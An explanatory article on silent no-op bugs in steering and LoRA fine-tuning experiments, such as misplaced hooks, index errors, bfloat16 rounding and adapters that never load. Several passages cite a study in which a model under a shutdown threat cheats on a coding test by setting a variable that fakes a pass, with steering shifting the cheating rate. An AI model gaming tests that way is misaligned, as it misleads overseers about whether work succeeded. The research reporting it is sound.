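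According to Constable's *PyTorch 2.0 NNModule Support*, `torch.compile`, which translates a model into faster code, used to ignore any registered hooks in the compiled program. With those earlier versions, adding one line to speed up a working steering experiment could also have disabled the intervention.

Some researchers replace a method in the model's code instead of attaching a hook. This fails if the model doesn't use the class that they changed:

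```python
class Attention(nn.Module):
    def forward(self, hidden): ...

class FastAttention(Attention):
    def forward(self, hidden): ...      # same result, faster code

Attention.forward = attention_without_head_5
```

If the program built its model from `FastAttention`, replacing `forward` on a different attention class has no effect, because `FastAttention` has its own `forward`. A researcher can easily pick the wrong class, since both classes give the same results and the choice between them may depend on an option set when the model is loaded.

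### When index 0 selects one prompt

The fourth error comes from a change in Transformers, Hugging Face's library of language models. A layer's output has three dimensions: the prompt within the batch (the group of prompts that the model processes together), the token position, and the entries of the vector. Older versions of the library wrapped this tensor in a tuple, a fixed list that could also hold other results, so hooks written for them start by taking item 0:

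```python
def steer(module, inputs, output):
    hidden = output[0]
    hidden += strength * vector
```

According to sbhavani's pull request *fix(examples): te_llama compatibility with transformers >= 4.57* (2026), the Llama model's code in transformers 4.57 onwards is written for layers that return the tensor itself. Item 0 of that tensor is the first prompt in the batch, so a hook that edits item 0 of the layer's output still runs but applies the vector to only one prompt per batch.

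Splitting 500 questions into batches of eight gives 63 batches. The hook steers only the first question in each batch, so it steers 63 questions, or 12.6%. By the dilution formula, a 10-point effect appears as 1.3 points. A trial with a single prompt would not reveal the fault, because the hook would steer that prompt correctly.

In the older versions, the ablation `output[0][:, -1] = 0` erases the whole vector at the last token of every prompt. In the newer ones, the same line sets only one entry to zero in each vector of the first prompt, which is almost no change for a model whose vectors have 4,096 entries.

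The mismatch sbhavani found was easier to notice because it crashed the program. A custom layer still returned a tuple, but the newer Llama code expected a tensor. A reviewer asked whether returning a bare tensor would break older versions of the library, and sbhavani replied that the new code handled both. That reply looks doubtful, because the pull request describes the older Llama code as taking item 0 of whatever a layer returns, and item 0 of a bare tensor is the first prompt. The project then pinned the library versions in a requirements file, which protects anyone who installs from it.

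### Positions during generation

A language model produces an answer one token at a time. Most programs use a key-value cache, which stores intermediate attention results for earlier tokens, to avoid recomputing the whole text at each step. The first pass processes the entire prompt, but according to PyTorch's documentation for one such decoder, later steps receive only the position of the current token. In those steps, a hook that selects tokens by position gets a tensor with only one position.

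Suppose the prompt has 40 tokens, at positions 0 to 39, and `v` is the steering vector times its strength.

| Line in the hook | First pass (40 prompt tokens) | Each later pass (one new token) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `output[:, 5:10] += v` | Changes five prompt tokens | Changes nothing |
| `output[:, 45:50] += v` | Changes nothing | Changes nothing |
| `output[:, -1] += v` | Changes the last prompt token | Changes the new token |
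| `output[:, 5] += v` | Changes one prompt token | Stops with an error |

When a model generates text with a cache, each pass after the prompt processes only the newest token. If a researcher wants to steer tokens 5 to 10 of the answer to a 40-token prompt, the slice `5:10` changes the prompt instead, and `45:50` changes nothing. Python treats a slice beyond the end of a tensor as empty, and adding a vector to an empty slice raises no error. With the cache off, `45:50` would work, because each pass would process the whole text so far. A cache is supposed to affect only speed, so few people would look there for the cause of a null result.

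A hook can also fail if it is written for generation with a cache but runs without one. Some hooks act only when the tensor has exactly one position, so that they steer the answer and not the prompt. Without a cache, each forward pass processes the whole text so far, so the hook acts only if that text is one token long, which almost never happens.

With a cache, such a hook acts from the second answer token onwards. This is too late for questions with one-word answers, because the model chooses the first token during the first pass, from the last position of the prompt. The Hugging Face forum post *Dual-Phase Softmax Steering on Llama-2 Residual Stream Yields Identical POPE Results* describes this problem for POPE, a test of yes-or-no questions about whether an object appears in an image. The post adds a separate intervention for the first pass so that the vector can affect the choice of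 "yes" or "no".

In a batch, programs usually pad shorter prompts at the front so that all the prompts end at the same position. If a prompt has 12 padding tokens, the slice `5:10` falls entirely on padding, which the model's attention ignores. The hook then steers only the longer prompts. The edit also never reaches a long shared prompt if the program processes it once for the baseline, before attaching the hook, and reuses the stored cache in both conditions.

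### Edits made after the model has used the value

A forward hook runs after the module's `forward` method. If a researcher tries to remove information from an attention module's input by editing `inputs` in place in a forward hook, the edit has no effect on `forward`, according to the PyTorch documentation. The edit belongs in a pre-hook, which runs before `forward` and can replace the input.

By default, a pre-hook receives only the inputs that the calling code passes by position. If the model's code passes the residual stream by name, as in `attention(hidden_states=hidden)`, the pre-hook's `inputs` is an empty tuple. A hook that reads `inputs[0]` crashes, while one that loops over `inputs` and edits each item runs without error but changes nothing.

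Attention patterns are especially easy to edit too late. For each token i, the attention module calculates a set of weights A over the tokens up to and including i. It then uses them to add up the vectors v that those tokens supply:

result at i = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ vⱼ

Many modules return both the result and the weights. Suppose a researcher wants to test whether a model needs to attend to an image and writes this hook for the attention module:

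```python
def cut_attention(module, inputs, output):
    result, pattern = output
    pattern[..., image_positions] = 0
    return result, pattern
```

The hook returns its output correctly, but the model has already calculated `result` from the original weights, and later layers use only `result`. The edited weights can still be saved. *model output tracing*, a guide to Hugging Face's library, describes how the library collects attention weights from the module's second output after `forward` has finished. If the edit runs before the library collects them, a plot of the saved weights shows no attention to the image, as though the ablation had worked. The ablation takes effect only if the researcher changes the weights before the model calculates `result`, for example through the mask that tells the model which tokens to ignore.

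The order of hooks also affects measurements. PyTorch runs hooks registered for all modules before hooks registered for one module. If a researcher records activations with a global hook and steers with a hook on layer 16, the record for layer 16 contains the activations from before the edit. By default, hooks on the same module run in the order they were registered, so a recording hook registered before the steering hook also misses the edit. In both cases, the steering may work well while the recorded activations at layer 16 are the same as in the baseline, and any effect measured on those activations is exactly zero.

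### Layers counted from zero or one

Experiments often take a steering vector from one run and add it in another, so both runs must use the same layer. Hugging Face's library can return a list of hidden states, the residual-stream vectors at each depth. The first entry holds the token embeddings, computed before any layer runs. A model with 26 layers therefore gives a list of 27 entries, and `hidden_states[16]` is the output of `layers[15]`. A researcher who builds a vector from `hidden_states[16]` and hooks `layers[16]` adds it one layer too late.

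Layer labels in published work can cause the same mistake. *Emotion steering moves cheat*, a 2026 LessWrong post, hooks `layers[16]` of Google's Gemma-2-2B and calls the location "L17". The post states this, and the label matches the numbering of the hidden-states list, but someone who read only a chart label and hooked `layers[17]` would be one layer off.

Applying an intervention one layer away from the intended layer rarely makes it a complete no-op, because each layer adds only a limited amount to the residual stream and a vector that suits one layer usually has some effect at the next. The experiment then tests a slightly different intervention from the one intended, and a small loss of effect would be hard to distinguish from chance variation.

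An intervention on the last layer at the wrong positions can have no effect. The last layer's output at a given position affects only the prediction of the next token, and a model generating an answer uses only the prediction at the final position. Erasing the last layer's output at every earlier prompt token therefore leaves the answer unchanged, even if the hook works perfectly. The same edit one layer earlier can change the answer, because the last layer's attention still reads those tokens.

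The hook may also be on a different part of the network with a similar name. In an example from PyTorch's guide, one module is named `l1` and another, nested inside a smaller network, is named `net.l1`. A program that takes the first module whose name ends in "l1" gets the outer one. Models that handle images typically have two stacks of numbered layers, one for images and one for text. If a search by name picks layer 16 of the image stack, the hook changes how the model processes images and never runs on a text-only question.

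### How far a vector can turn the residual stream

Researchers can easily add a steering vector that is too small by accident, like the one in the 9.11 experiment, because they often scale vectors to length 1 to compare strengths across experiments. Residual stream vectors are much longer. If one has length 200, steering at strength 1 adds a vector only 0.5% as long.

Models of the Llama type rescale the residual stream to a standard length before each attention or feed-forward step reads it, so what matters to those steps is mainly its direction. The largest turn that an added vector of length s can cause in a stream of length R, when s is smaller than R, satisfies

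sin θ = s / R.

For s = 1 and R = 200, the maximum angle θ is 0.29 degrees. Most vectors of length 1 turn the stream by less, because only those at one particular angle to it reach the maximum.

| Length of the added vector | Largest turn, stream of length 200 | Largest turn, stream of length 400 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.29° | 0.14° |
| 10 | 2.9° | 1.4° |
| 20 | 5.7° | 2.9° |
| 60 | 17.5° | 8.6° |

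*Emotion steering moves cheat* set the steering strength as a fraction of the residual stream's length, which was about 400 at the steered layer. In the test scenario, the model had failed a coding test seven times, faced a shutdown threat, and could cheat by setting a variable that faked a pass. Adding a vector that combined calm and confidence, at 0.15 of the stream's length, raised the cheating rate from 26% to 44%, and subtracting it lowered the rate to 4%, with 50 responses per condition. The added vector was therefore about 60 long, and a researcher who added the same direction with a length of 1 would probably have seen no effect.

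The angle is a rough guide, because a small turn can matter if the model is very sensitive to that direction. The effect depends on how large the added vector is compared with the normal variation along the same direction. If that variation is about 0.2, a vector of length 1 is a large change even though it turns the stream by less than a third of a degree.

The forum post about POPE may be a case of too small a dose. Its author steered 18 layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images, and got exactly the baseline results. Raising the strength from 1 to 4 and the target share of attention on the image from 0.2 to 0.5 did not help. A reply suggested that the steering might have been a silent no-op, or might have changed attention without affecting the yes-or-no decision. It proposed running the model once on the prompt, with and without the vector, and comparing the scores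 of the two answers.

The posted code suggests a more specific explanation. It calculates the gradient, which is how fast the image's share of attention rises as the residual stream moves. It then adds the gradient multiplied by the factor needed to reach the target, with that factor capped at 0.5. If the share is 0.1 below the target, the cap applies unless the gradient's length is more than about 0.45. A gradient that long would mean that moving the stream by one unit raises the average share of attention by 45 percentage points, which seems implausible.

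Where the cap applies, the added vector is half the gradient times the strength, whatever the target. Raising the target from 0.2 to 0.5 would therefore not have changed the vector in any layer where the cap already applied. If the gradient had a length of 0.05, the vector would have a length of 0.025 at strength 1 and 0.1 at strength 4. Both are far smaller than the vector of length 1 in the table, and the model's 16-bit arithmetic could round away part of a vector that small.

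Another fault raised in the reply matters less. The code always assumes the image tokens are at positions 1 to 576, but a few text tokens come before the image, so the assumed positions are off by only a few.

The exact match in POPE results is also weaker evidence of a no-op than it seems. The program always took the most likely token and recorded only "yes" or "no", so a small change in the probabilities could leave every recorded answer the same.

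### Why a null result from steering seems normal

All of these errors make steering appear ineffective, a result that the literature gives researchers reason to expect. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) took three steering methods that had previously been studied on only a few models and tested them on up to 36 models from 14 families, with between 1.5 and 70 billion parameters. Many models showed no improvement, and some got worse.

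DoLa, one of the three methods, compares the probabilities that the final layer gives to each possible next token with those from an earlier layer, and favours the tokens whose probability rose most, instead of adding a vector. Da Silva and colleagues tested it on ten models with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and searched for the best settings for each model. On the single-answer version of the test, DoLa improved two models, made no difference to five, and made three worse. The largest gain was from 26% to 32%, on the original Llama with 7 billion parameters, and the largest loss was from 44% to 39%, on Qwen 2 with 72 billion. On FACTOR, a test of factual accuracy in news text, three models improved, four stayed the same and three got worse, and only one gain was larger than a point.

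Four of the ten models had the same scores with and without DoLa, to two decimals, on all three of the paper's TruthfulQA measures. A change that never reached those models would give the same figures. There is also a mathematical reason why a correct implementation could do so. DoLa scores each token x by

log( q_final(x) / q_early(x) )

and then converts the scores back into probabilities. If the early layer gives all the likely tokens about the same probability, the division changes nothing that matters, and the result is roughly the final layer's own probabilities. The paper's measurements point in this direction. Correct and incorrect answers both had low probabilities in early layers and rose sharply at the same layer. The gains on two models show that the code can change scores, so the innocent explanation is the more likely one, but the score table alone doesn't settle it.

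The other two methods, function vectors and task vectors, are closer to steering in the narrow sense. Each compresses a few worked examples of a task into a vector, which the researcher adds to the model's activations or substitutes for them. Da Silva and colleagues tried both on 11 tasks, such as translating words or naming capitals, and searched every layer for the best place to apply the vector. Performance varied widely between models. They left Gemma 2 and OLMo 2 out of the task-vector results because Hugging Face's library had changed its handling of caching and tokens between versions.

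Results also vary within a single model. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, steered Llama 2-7B-Chat on 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Steering worked on average, but its effect varied in size from question to question and was unreliable for many behaviours. A steering vector is usually the average of many differences between pairs of activations, and Braun found that steering is more reliable when those differences point in similar directions. A null result is therefore more suggestive of a bug when the differences agree closely than when they scatter.

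*Emotion steering moves cheat* reports that steering with a direction built from stories about authorised and unauthorised actions changed the cheating rate by 14 to 52 points between negative and positive strengths in seven tests, and by almost nothing in three others. Subtracting directions that predicted cheating from the model's activations during generation had little effect in most comparisons. In five of six, the cheating rate stayed within 10 points of its starting value, according to both language models that judged the responses.

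The successful steering shows that the model could be steered, but it used a different hook from the subtraction, so it doesn't prove that the subtraction took effect. The wording of the responses is better evidence. In one scenario, the share that described the cheat as a use of existing infrastructure rose from 50% to 73% according to one judge, and from 17% to 60% according to the other, so the subtraction probably did something. The evidence is still thin. It comes from one small model, the judges agreed only moderately on what counted as cheating, and LessWrong's automated filter rejected the post under its rule against text written by language models.

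How often a method fails when applied correctly affects how likely a flat result is to come from a silent no-op. Suppose that one steering experiment in ten contains a silent no-op (an invented figure), and that a correctly applied method fails to help in eight cases out of ten, as DoLa did on the one-answer version of TruthfulQA. The probability that a flat result comes from a no-op is then 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8), or 12%. If the method failed only one time in twenty, that probability would be 69%. A researcher who knows how often steering fails therefore has good reason to believe a flat result, and less reason to check the hook.

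## Fine-tuning that leaves the intended weights unchanged

Fine-tuning continues training an existing model on new examples, adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its output. Suppose the researcher with the 500 arithmetic questions drops the written instruction and instead fine-tunes the model on worked solutions that check every calculation. The baseline is the original model, and the intervention is the change in the weights. That change can affect a score only if the training loop makes it, a file on disk stores it, and a second program loads it.

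```python
optimizer = torch.optim.AdamW(model.parameters(), lr=1e-5)

for inputs, targets in examples:
    optimizer.zero_grad()
    loss = loss_fn(model(inputs), targets)
    loss.backward()
    optimizer.step()

model.save_pretrained("check-v1")
```

The loop follows the order in PyTorch's *torch.optim* (2025). Including the evaluation afterwards, the experiment has six stages, and the program repeats the first three for every batch of examples.

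1. Loss: the program runs the model and calculates the loss, a number that is high when the model gives the correct text a low probability.
2. Gradient: `loss.backward()` works out, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased.
3. Update: `optimizer.step()` moves each weight in the optimiser's list in the direction that should lower the loss. The learning rate, `lr`, controls how far.
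4. Save: the program writes the weights to a folder, called a checkpoint.
5. Load: the evaluation program reads the checkpoint.
6. Evaluate: the loaded model answers the 500 questions.

### Weights that get no gradient

Every weight tensor in PyTorch has a `requires_grad` setting, which researchers turn off to freeze parts of the model and save memory. If an agent freezes every weight by mistake, `loss.backward()` stops with an error because it has no gradient to calculate. A single trainable tensor is enough to prevent the error, so if an agent freezes all 26 layers when it meant to freeze 16, the run proceeds normally but trains only the output head, the last matrix before the word probabilities.

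A program can also cut the path along which gradients travel:

```python
hidden = first_layers(inputs).detach()
loss = loss_fn(last_layers(hidden), targets)
```

`detach()` returns a tensor with the same values but no record of how the model calculated them. The loss is still correct, but `backward()` stops at the detached tensor, so the weights in `first_layers` get no gradient. Running the early layers inside a `torch.no_grad()` block has the same effect. The optimiser skips weights without a gradient and gives no warning.

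Weights can also stay unchanged if they are unfrozen after the optimiser is created, because many programs give the optimiser only the weights that are trainable at that point. For example, if a program trains the output head first and unfreezes layer 20 later, layer 20 gets gradients but the optimiser never updates it.

### An optimiser that updates the old tensor

An optimiser stores references to particular tensors in memory, not their positions in the model. If the program puts a new tensor in the same position, the optimiser still refers to the old one.

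```python
optimizer = torch.optim.AdamW(model.parameters(), lr=1e-5)
model.hidden.weight = torch.nn.Parameter(new_weights)    # not in the optimiser's list
```

In the PyTorch forum thread *Loss is changing but the weights are not*, Jpj gave a hidden layer custom starting weights, trained for ten passes through the data, and found that the loss had changed but the weights had not. Another user, K. Frank, pointed out that the program had created the optimiser before replacing the weights, so the optimiser never updated the new ones. It still updated the layer's bias, a separate set of numbers added to the layer's output, and this changed the loss. Putting the new values into the existing weight tensor, or creating the optimiser after the replacement, fixes the problem. Jpj's check was also faulty, because it compared the tensor with itself instead of with a copy from before training, and would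 have found no change in any case.

Checking the gradients doesn't reveal that a new tensor is missing from the optimiser's list. The tensor still takes part in the calculation, so `backward()` gives it a valid gradient. That gradient also adds up from batch to batch, because `optimizer.zero_grad()` clears gradients only for tensors in the list. A log of gradient sizes would therefore show large values at a layer whose weights never change.

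In the forum thread *Optimizer.step not working though grads exist after requires_grad_ switch*, a user switched on `requires_grad` and confirmed that the gradients existed, but the weights did not change after the update. The problem arose because the program had reloaded the model after creating the optimiser, not because of the switch, and creating a new optimiser fixed it. In another thread, *New model means new optimizer?*, a user asks about a training object whose model the program swaps during the run. The answer is again to create a new optimiser, because the old one refers to the parameters it first received.

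The optimiser can also hold the right tensors with the wrong learning rate. PyTorch lets a program divide the weights into groups with their own options, and the `lr` outside the groups applies only to groups that lack one:

```python
groups = [
    {"params": model.layers.parameters(), "lr": 0.01},
    {"params": model.head.parameters()},       # no rate of its own
]
optimizer = torch.optim.SGD(groups, lr=0.001)
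```

If the other layers have their own learning rates, changing the final `lr` from 0.001 to 0.01 affects only the output head. Resuming from a checkpoint can undo even that change, because PyTorch's `load_state_dict` restores the optimiser's saved learning rate and overwrites the value the program set earlier. Two runs resumed from the same checkpoint with different learning rates in their code may therefore train identically.

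### Why an untrained LoRA adapter reproduces the base model

Fine-tuning all the weights of a large model takes a lot of memory. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, freezes a weight matrix W and trains two much smaller matrices, A and B, which together form an adapter. For an input x, the layer calculates

y = Wx + (α/r) BAx.

The rank r is the number of rows in A and columns in B, and α sets the adapter's strength. If W is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, it contains about 16.8 million numbers, while a rank-16 adapter contains 131,072.

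NVIDIA's *LoRA Fine-Tuning* explains that B starts at zero, so BA is also zero. The layer therefore calculates y = Wx, and the model initially reproduces the base model exactly. Hugging Face's *LoRA*, the guide to the method in its PEFT fine-tuning library, describes the default start, with random numbers in A and zeros in B, as a no-op that lets the adapter learn new behaviour gradually.

The gradients show why A can't be zero too. Let s = α/r, and let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to the combined matrix W + sBA. The chain rule gives

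gradient of B = s G Aᵀ
gradient of A = s Bᵀ G.

At the first step B is zero, so A's gradient is zero and A doesn't move. B's gradient depends on A, which is random, so B does move. From the second step, both matrices usually have a gradient. If both started at zero, both gradients would stay zero however long the training ran. (An agent that inspects the first step and finds no gradient on A has found the normal behaviour, not a bug.)

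Because LoRA initializes B to zero, any fault that leaves B unchanged gives back the original model, with its normal fluency and score. Random values in B would change the output, and someone might notice. PEFT's `init_lora_weights=False` setting makes the adapter change the output from the start, but Hugging Face recommends it only for debugging and testing.

A properly attached adapter can also train too little. Adam, the optimiser used for most fine-tuning, typically moves a weight by at most about the learning rate per step. After 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.00001, an entry of B that started at zero is therefore unlikely to be much above 0.001. *Beyond Zero Initialization*, a theoretical analysis, concludes that starting both A and B away from zero makes LoRA less sensitive to badly chosen learning rates, especially small ones. When B starts at zero, as is standard, a short run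 at a low learning rate changes the weights only slightly, so a null result gives little evidence about the effect of the training data.

### Target names that match only some of the modules

A researcher using LoRA must choose which matrices get an adapter. In PEFT, the researcher usually lists module names, such as `q_proj` and `v_proj`, two of the matrices in the attention module, and the library attaches an adapter wherever a name matches.

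A LoRA adapter may miss some layers if its target module name doesn't exist in all of them. *v_proj does not exist on 5 of the 30 layers*, which a user had Claude write after many hours of LoRA training, reports that an adapter aimed at `v_proj` attaches to only 25 of the 30 layers in Google's Gemma 4 26B-A4B. It also reports that PEFT raises an error only when nothing matches the name. This is one user's account, not library documentation. If this account is right, the only ordinary sign of the fault is fewer trainable parameters than expected.

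Few researchers know what number to expect, but it is easy to calculate. Hugging Face's LoRA guide has an example with rank 16 on the query and value matrices, plus a trainable classifier, and prints a total of 667,493 trainable parameters. The total fits a model with 12 layers whose vectors have 768 entries:

- each adapted matrix has 16 × 768 + 768 × 16 = 24,576 adapter numbers;
- two matrices in each of 12 layers make 589,824;
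- a classifier with 101 classes adds 101 × 769 = 77,669.

If the name for the value matrices matched nothing, the total would be 372,581. The program would print that figure without a warning, and training would start.

Libraries differ in how strictly they check module names. *LoRA Fine-Tuning* describes an NVIDIA library for physics models that raises an error if no layer matches. *bridge.peft.module matcher*, from a different NVIDIA library, documents a warning for each requested name that matches no module, so a misspelt `v_porj` listed with a correct `q_proj` would produce a warning. Neither check would catch the Gemma case, where `v_proj` matches 25 layers and misses five.

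Some weights have no module of their own for a list of target modules to match. Each layer of a mixture-of-experts model contains many alternative blocks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. Many of these models in Hugging Face's Transformers library store the experts' weights as parameters instead of linear modules. PEFT normally attaches LoRA by replacing a module's `forward` method, which a bare parameter doesn't have, so the researcher has to name these weights in a separate option, `target_parameters`. *Fix* (NanoCode012, 2026) reports the same problem in a fine-tuning tool, where the usual target list did not reach the experts properly after version 5 of Transformers.

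When fine-tuning misses some of the intended weights, the result is easy to mistake for a weak effect. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, for a library that trains language models, reproduces a finding that LoRA on the attention matrices alone performs worse than LoRA on all weight matrices, even when the rank is raised to match the number of parameters. It recommends the setting `all-linear`, which selects the linear modules. If a model stores its experts as bare parameters rather than as linear modules, that setting should miss them, and the researcher would get something closer to the attention-only result even though the setting's name suggests broader coverage.

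Layer names cause a similar problem in experiments that compare ranks. PEFT's `rank_pattern` option sets the rank of chosen layers and leaves the rest at the default. Hugging Face's example has three layers called `foo`, one at the top level of the model and two nested deeper. The pattern `^foo` matches only the top one, because `^` requires the full name to start with `foo`. If the default rank were 8, an experiment that used this pattern to test rank 42 would leave the two nested layers at rank 8 in both conditions.

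Two conditions can also end up training the same weights in a notebook, where the model stays in memory from one piece of code to the next. According to *FIX #2295* (githubnemo, 2025), calling PEFT's `get_peft_model` on a model that already has adapters may leave the number of trainable parameters unchanged, even with a new configuration, for instance when the new target modules are a subset of the old ones. A researcher who trains adapters on the query and value matrices and then sets up a query-only condition may therefore train both sets of adapters again. Since January 2025, PEFT has warned about the second call and suggested unloading the first adapter.

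### Updates that round back to the old weight

A weight may stay unchanged even when the gradient is correct and the optimiser holds the right tensor, because of the format in which the computer stores the number. The bfloat16 format uses 16 bits per weight, half as many as the older standard float32, and gives each number only eight significant binary digits.

Between one power of two and the next, bfloat16 has 128 evenly spaced values. The weight 0.1 lies between 1/16 and 1/8, so the gap between neighbouring values there is

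(1/16) / 128 = 1/2048 ≈ 0.00049.

In bfloat16, the closest available value to 0.1 is 205/2048, or about 0.1001. If the optimiser adds 0.00001 to a weight stored at that value, the exact result is about 0.10011. The next available value up is about 0.1006, so the computer rounds the result back to the old value. To change the weight, an update would have to exceed half the gap, about 0.00024, which is 24 times larger. Each later step starts from the same stored number, so a thousand updates of 0.00001 in the same direction leave the weight unchanged when they should move it by 0.01.

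Smaller weights have closer neighbours, so the same update can move them.

| Stored weight (about) | Gap to the next value | Smallest update that survives | Effect of adding 0.00001 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.00049 | 0.00024 | None |
| 0.01 | 0.000061 | 0.000031 | None |
| 0.003 | 0.000015 | 0.0000076 | Rises by 0.000015 |
| 0.001 | 0.0000076 | 0.0000038 | Rises by 0.0000076 |

At this update size, weights below about 0.004 change, though in steps that are too big or too small, and weights above that stay the same. The run therefore trains only an unintended subset of the weights.

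Adam's updates are about as large as the learning rate, so an update of 0.00001 is realistic for fine-tuning. *bf16 absorbs RL-scale updates*, an interactive page, covers this effect in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards. It estimates that, at the usual learning rates, one step changes the stored value of about 1% of the weights in a model with 0.6 billion parameters. The page presents this as a convenience, because sending only the changed weights to another machine takes 20 to 35 megabytes per step instead of 1.2 gigabytes. Whether the other 99% are stuck depends on whether the training program also keeps a more precise copy of the weights.

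A master weight is a float32 copy of a weight. The program adds updates to this copy, where the gap between adjacent values near 0.1 is less than a hundred-millionth, then rounds the result to bfloat16 for the fast calculations. If each update adds 0.00001 to a weight of 0.1, the total change reaches 0.00025 after 25 updates. This is more than half the bfloat16 gap, so the bfloat16 copy moves to its next value. NVIDIA's *mixed precision training* describes a set-up in which the model stays in bfloat16 while the optimiser keeps the master weights in float32. A program without master weights can use stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random with odds that make the average correct. The same update would then move the weight a full gap about once in 49 steps.

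The names of the precision settings are easy to confuse. *defeating the trainer generator precision mismatch in trl* distinguishes the setting that fixes the format of the stored weights from autocast, which fixes the format of the matrix multiplications. If an agent loads the model in bfloat16 to save memory and then turns on autocast, its log may contain the phrase "mixed precision", but the updates still accumulate in bfloat16 unless the optimiser keeps its own master weights.

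LoRA avoids much of this problem because its B matrix starts at zero, where bfloat16 values are very dense, so the first updates survive. But with updates of 0.00001, an entry of B in bfloat16 would stop growing at about 0.004. PEFT has converted adapter weights to float32 automatically since version 0.12.0, according to Hugging Face's *PEFT documentation*. Merging a finished adapter into a bfloat16 base model brings the problem back. For example, a weight of 0.1 that the adapter would change by 0.0001 rounds back to its original value.

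### Adapters lost in saving and loading

Training can also succeed without the trained weights being saved. In the forum thread *Why Is My Fine-Tuned RoBERTa (Text classification) Model Only Predicting One Category/Class?*, a user reports an accuracy of 0.99965 at the end of training, but the saved model put every text in the same category. The user noticed that the adapter file in the final folder was empty, while an earlier one, from before the user merged the adapter into the model, was about 7 megabytes. Copying the earlier file over did not help, so the empty file may be only part of the explanation.

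Some empty adapter files come from copied code. A reply in *Different results from checkpoint evaluation when loading fine-tuned LLM model* traces unsaved adapters to a passage from alpaca-lora, a popular early fine-tuning script. The passage replaces the model's `state_dict` method, which returns all its weights by name, with a version that returns only the adapter's weights under shortened names. PEFT's own saving function probably then applies the same filter again, matches nothing because the full names are gone, and writes an empty file.

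A checkpoint is a table of named tensors, which are matched to the model by name when the file is loaded. A key is missing if it is in the model but not in the file, and unexpected if it is in the file but not in the model. According to Hugging Face's *[PEFT] Add warning for missing key in LoRA adapter*, Transformers used to warn only about unexpected keys when it loaded a LoRA adapter. An empty file has no unexpected keys, so in those versions it would have loaded without a warning, leaving B at zero. Transformers now warns about missing keys too.

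Sometimes the researcher causes the mismatch by giving the adapter a natural name, such as "lora". In PEFT, the names of all LoRA weights contain `lora_`. If the adapter's name is part of that prefix, PEFT loads the file but fails to match the weights, and it initialises the adapter from scratch (pzdkn, 2024, *Fix*). pzdkn's change, merged by PEFT's maintainers in December 2024, adds a warning but leaves this behaviour as it was, so an agent that ignores warnings will still evaluate the base model under the adapter's name.

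Two similar functions are easy to mix up:

```python
model = get_peft_model(base, config)                  # creates a new adapter, with B at zero
model = PeftModel.from_pretrained(base, "check-v1")   # loads the trained adapter
```

Hugging Face's PEFT documentation lists loading a trained adapter with `get_peft_model` as a cause of bad results. An agent can easily make this mistake by copying the set-up lines from the training script into the evaluation script. The number of trainable parameters will still be right, because the new adapter that `get_peft_model` creates has the same shape as the trained one.

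This failure is easier to notice in classifiers. If the file lacks the trained classification head, the Transformers library initializes one with random weights and warns that the model probably needs training. The score then falls to roughly chance, which few people would record as "no effect".

### Evaluations that open the base model

Even a complete checkpoint helps only if the evaluation uses it. A LoRA checkpoint contains the adapter and a small configuration file, which includes the name of the base model. An evaluation script might read that file and stop one line too early:

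```python
settings = json.load(open("check-v1/adapter_config.json"))
model = AutoModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained(settings["base_model_name_or_path"])
# missing: model = PeftModel.from_pretrained(model, "check-v1")
```

The script opened the `check-v1` folder, and the results file will probably have `check-v1` in its name, but the 500 answers come from the original model.

An evaluation can also run on the base model by mistake when the models are on a server. vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, can hold a base model and several adapters at once, and the `model` field of each request selects one of them. If the researcher starts the server with the adapter but leaves the base model's name in the evaluation script's requests, the server uses the base model, even though its start-up log shows that the adapter loaded. The experiment then compares the base model with itself.

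An experiment can also apply the intervention to both conditions by mistake. `get_peft_model(base, config)` modifies `base` in place, so after training, `base` contains the trained adapter. An agent that then evaluates `base` as its baseline in the same program compares the fine-tuned model with itself.

### Why the loss curve may still fall

Researchers usually judge fine-tuning by plotting the loss, and with most of the faults above the plot still looks normal. Faults in saving, loading and evaluation don't affect it, because the training program calculates the loss from the model in its own memory, where the weights did change. This is why the user with the empty adapter file had near-perfect figures.

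If the fault lies in the training loop, other weights may lower the loss. Even a bias can do a good deal. Take a task with three labels, where 80% of the examples have the first label and 10% have each of the others. A model that gives every label the same probability has an average loss of ln 3, or 1.10. Now suppose that the only trainable numbers are three biases, one per label. They can't respond to the text, but they can learn the labels' frequencies, and the loss falls to

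−(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.1 ln 0.1 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.64.

The curve would drop by more than 40% although the model has learned nothing about the examples themselves.

An output head can learn a task even if the LoRA adapters fail to train, because its inputs are the vectors that the frozen layers produce. In Hugging Face's LoRA example, the classifier has only 77,669 of the 667,493 trainable parameters, but it could still learn to separate the classes wherever the original model's vectors already distinguish them, as they do for many tasks. The researcher would then see a falling loss and a respectable score. An experiment on LoRA rank would show no effect, because the runs would differ only in the adapters, which never trained.

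A regulariser adds a penalty to the loss to push weights towards some property. If the code applies it to the embeddings instead of the intended layers, the plotted penalty still shrinks, which can make the regulariser seem to be working as intended.

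## The view that the fault lies in the code

A misspelt key, a hook without a `return` and an adapter that never loads can each be traced to a wrong line of code. Writers on failed experiments variously blame the code, the design of the experiment, and the way researchers judge null results. These are emphases rather than declared camps, and one paper often combines them. For example, *How Do Injected Bugs Affect Deep Learning?*, by Jia, Zhong and colleagues, studies faults in code but also advises researchers to build strong theories that explain why a result improved.

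Those who blame the code argue that if the instruction to check each calculation never enters the prompt, some line fails to pass it on. A reader who traces the text from the command line to the scored answers will find that line without a second run, statistics or an estimate of the instruction's true effect. Researchers who disagree about whether the instruction should help will still agree that the program dropped it.

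The repair is also small, since restoring the missing argument changes one line and leaves the hypothesis, the 500 questions and the scoring as they were. A researcher who responded to the flat score with more questions and more seeds would only measure the difference between two identical programs more precisely. On this view, research agents produce more of an old kind of defect, and the remedy is to read the code, trace the value and test the parts, as programmers already do.

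### Silent bugs inside Keras and TensorFlow

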